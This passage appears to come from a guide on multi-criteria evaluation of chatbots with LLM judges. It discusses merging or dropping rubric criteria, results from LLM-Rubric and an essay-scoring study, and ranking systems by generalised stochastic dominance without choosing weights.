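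Merging two criteria makes sense when their scores never diverge, even on texts where they should. If fluency and readability scores fall equally in the pilot whether the damage is a translated phrase or a long sentence, the judge isn't distinguishing them, and reporting both scores would overstate their precision. If the scores diverge in the pilot but not on the real chats, the judge can distinguish the criteria, but the chats don't vary in that way. A developer could then report one score for now, but should keep the separate definitions in case a later generator writes fluent but difficult sentences.

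A criterion also adds little to a ranking when nearly all texts score at the top of its scale, as with grammar in Chung and Freienthal's English dialogues. A developer could leave it out of the ranking but keep it as a pass-or-fail check, since a future update might introduce errors.

Someone who only wants to choose the best chatbot may not need separate scores, but asking several questions can still make a single overall score more accurate. LLM-Rubric predicted overall satisfaction much better with nine questions than with one. The benefit depends on the quality of the answers. In *ICLE++* (2026), a study of essay scoring, adding predicted scores for separate traits didn't always improve predictions of an essay's overall score, but using human trait scores made them much better.

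LLM-Rubric also shows how a developer might decide which questions to drop. Removing the question about redundancy raised its error on the real conversations only from 0.422 to 0.424, while removing the question about whether citations were present raised it to 0.573. People may still mind repetition, but GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy correlated at only 0.03 with theirs, so a better judge might have made the question worth keeping.

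### Comparing separate scores without averaging them

If the scores stay separate, a developer still has to compare chatbots. Averaging the scores requires weights, and the choice of weights can determine which chatbot wins. Suppose chatbot A averages 3.8 for fluency and 3.0 for coherence, while B averages 3.2 and 3.8. With equal weights, B wins by 3.5 to 3.4. If fluency counts twice as much as coherence, A wins by about 3.5 to 3.4.

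*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* avoids choosing weights by using generalised stochastic dominance. One system dominates another only if its expected value is at least as high under every way of valuing the scores that respects their order. For example, someone may care much more about coherence than fluency, but can't prefer a lower coherence score when everything else is equal. The systems that no other system strictly dominates are called the front. A and B above would both be on the front, but a chatbot that scored lower than A on both criteria for every prompt would not.

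The method compares systems on all their scores, not just their averages. Suppose chatbot C always gets 3 for coherence, while D gets 2 on half its chats and 4 on the other half. Both average 3, but D has more chats that score 4 and C has more that score at least 3. Neither dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on whether excellent chats make up for bad ones.

The method can also combine automatic measures, where the size of a difference is meaningful, with human ratings, where often only the order is. A statistical test then checks whether a system belongs on the front for prompts beyond the sample. The researchers used one automatic measure and two human ratings to compare human-written continuations of texts with continuations from five methods of choosing a model's next word, and found that none of the five methods dominated the human writing.

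However, the front may contain several systems, or even all of them, and the developer then has to decide which criteria matter most. The method also doesn't correct errors in the scores. If a judge raises coherence scores for chatbots with good grammar, a chatbot that writes grammatically but loses track of the conversation could appear to dominate one that follows it better.
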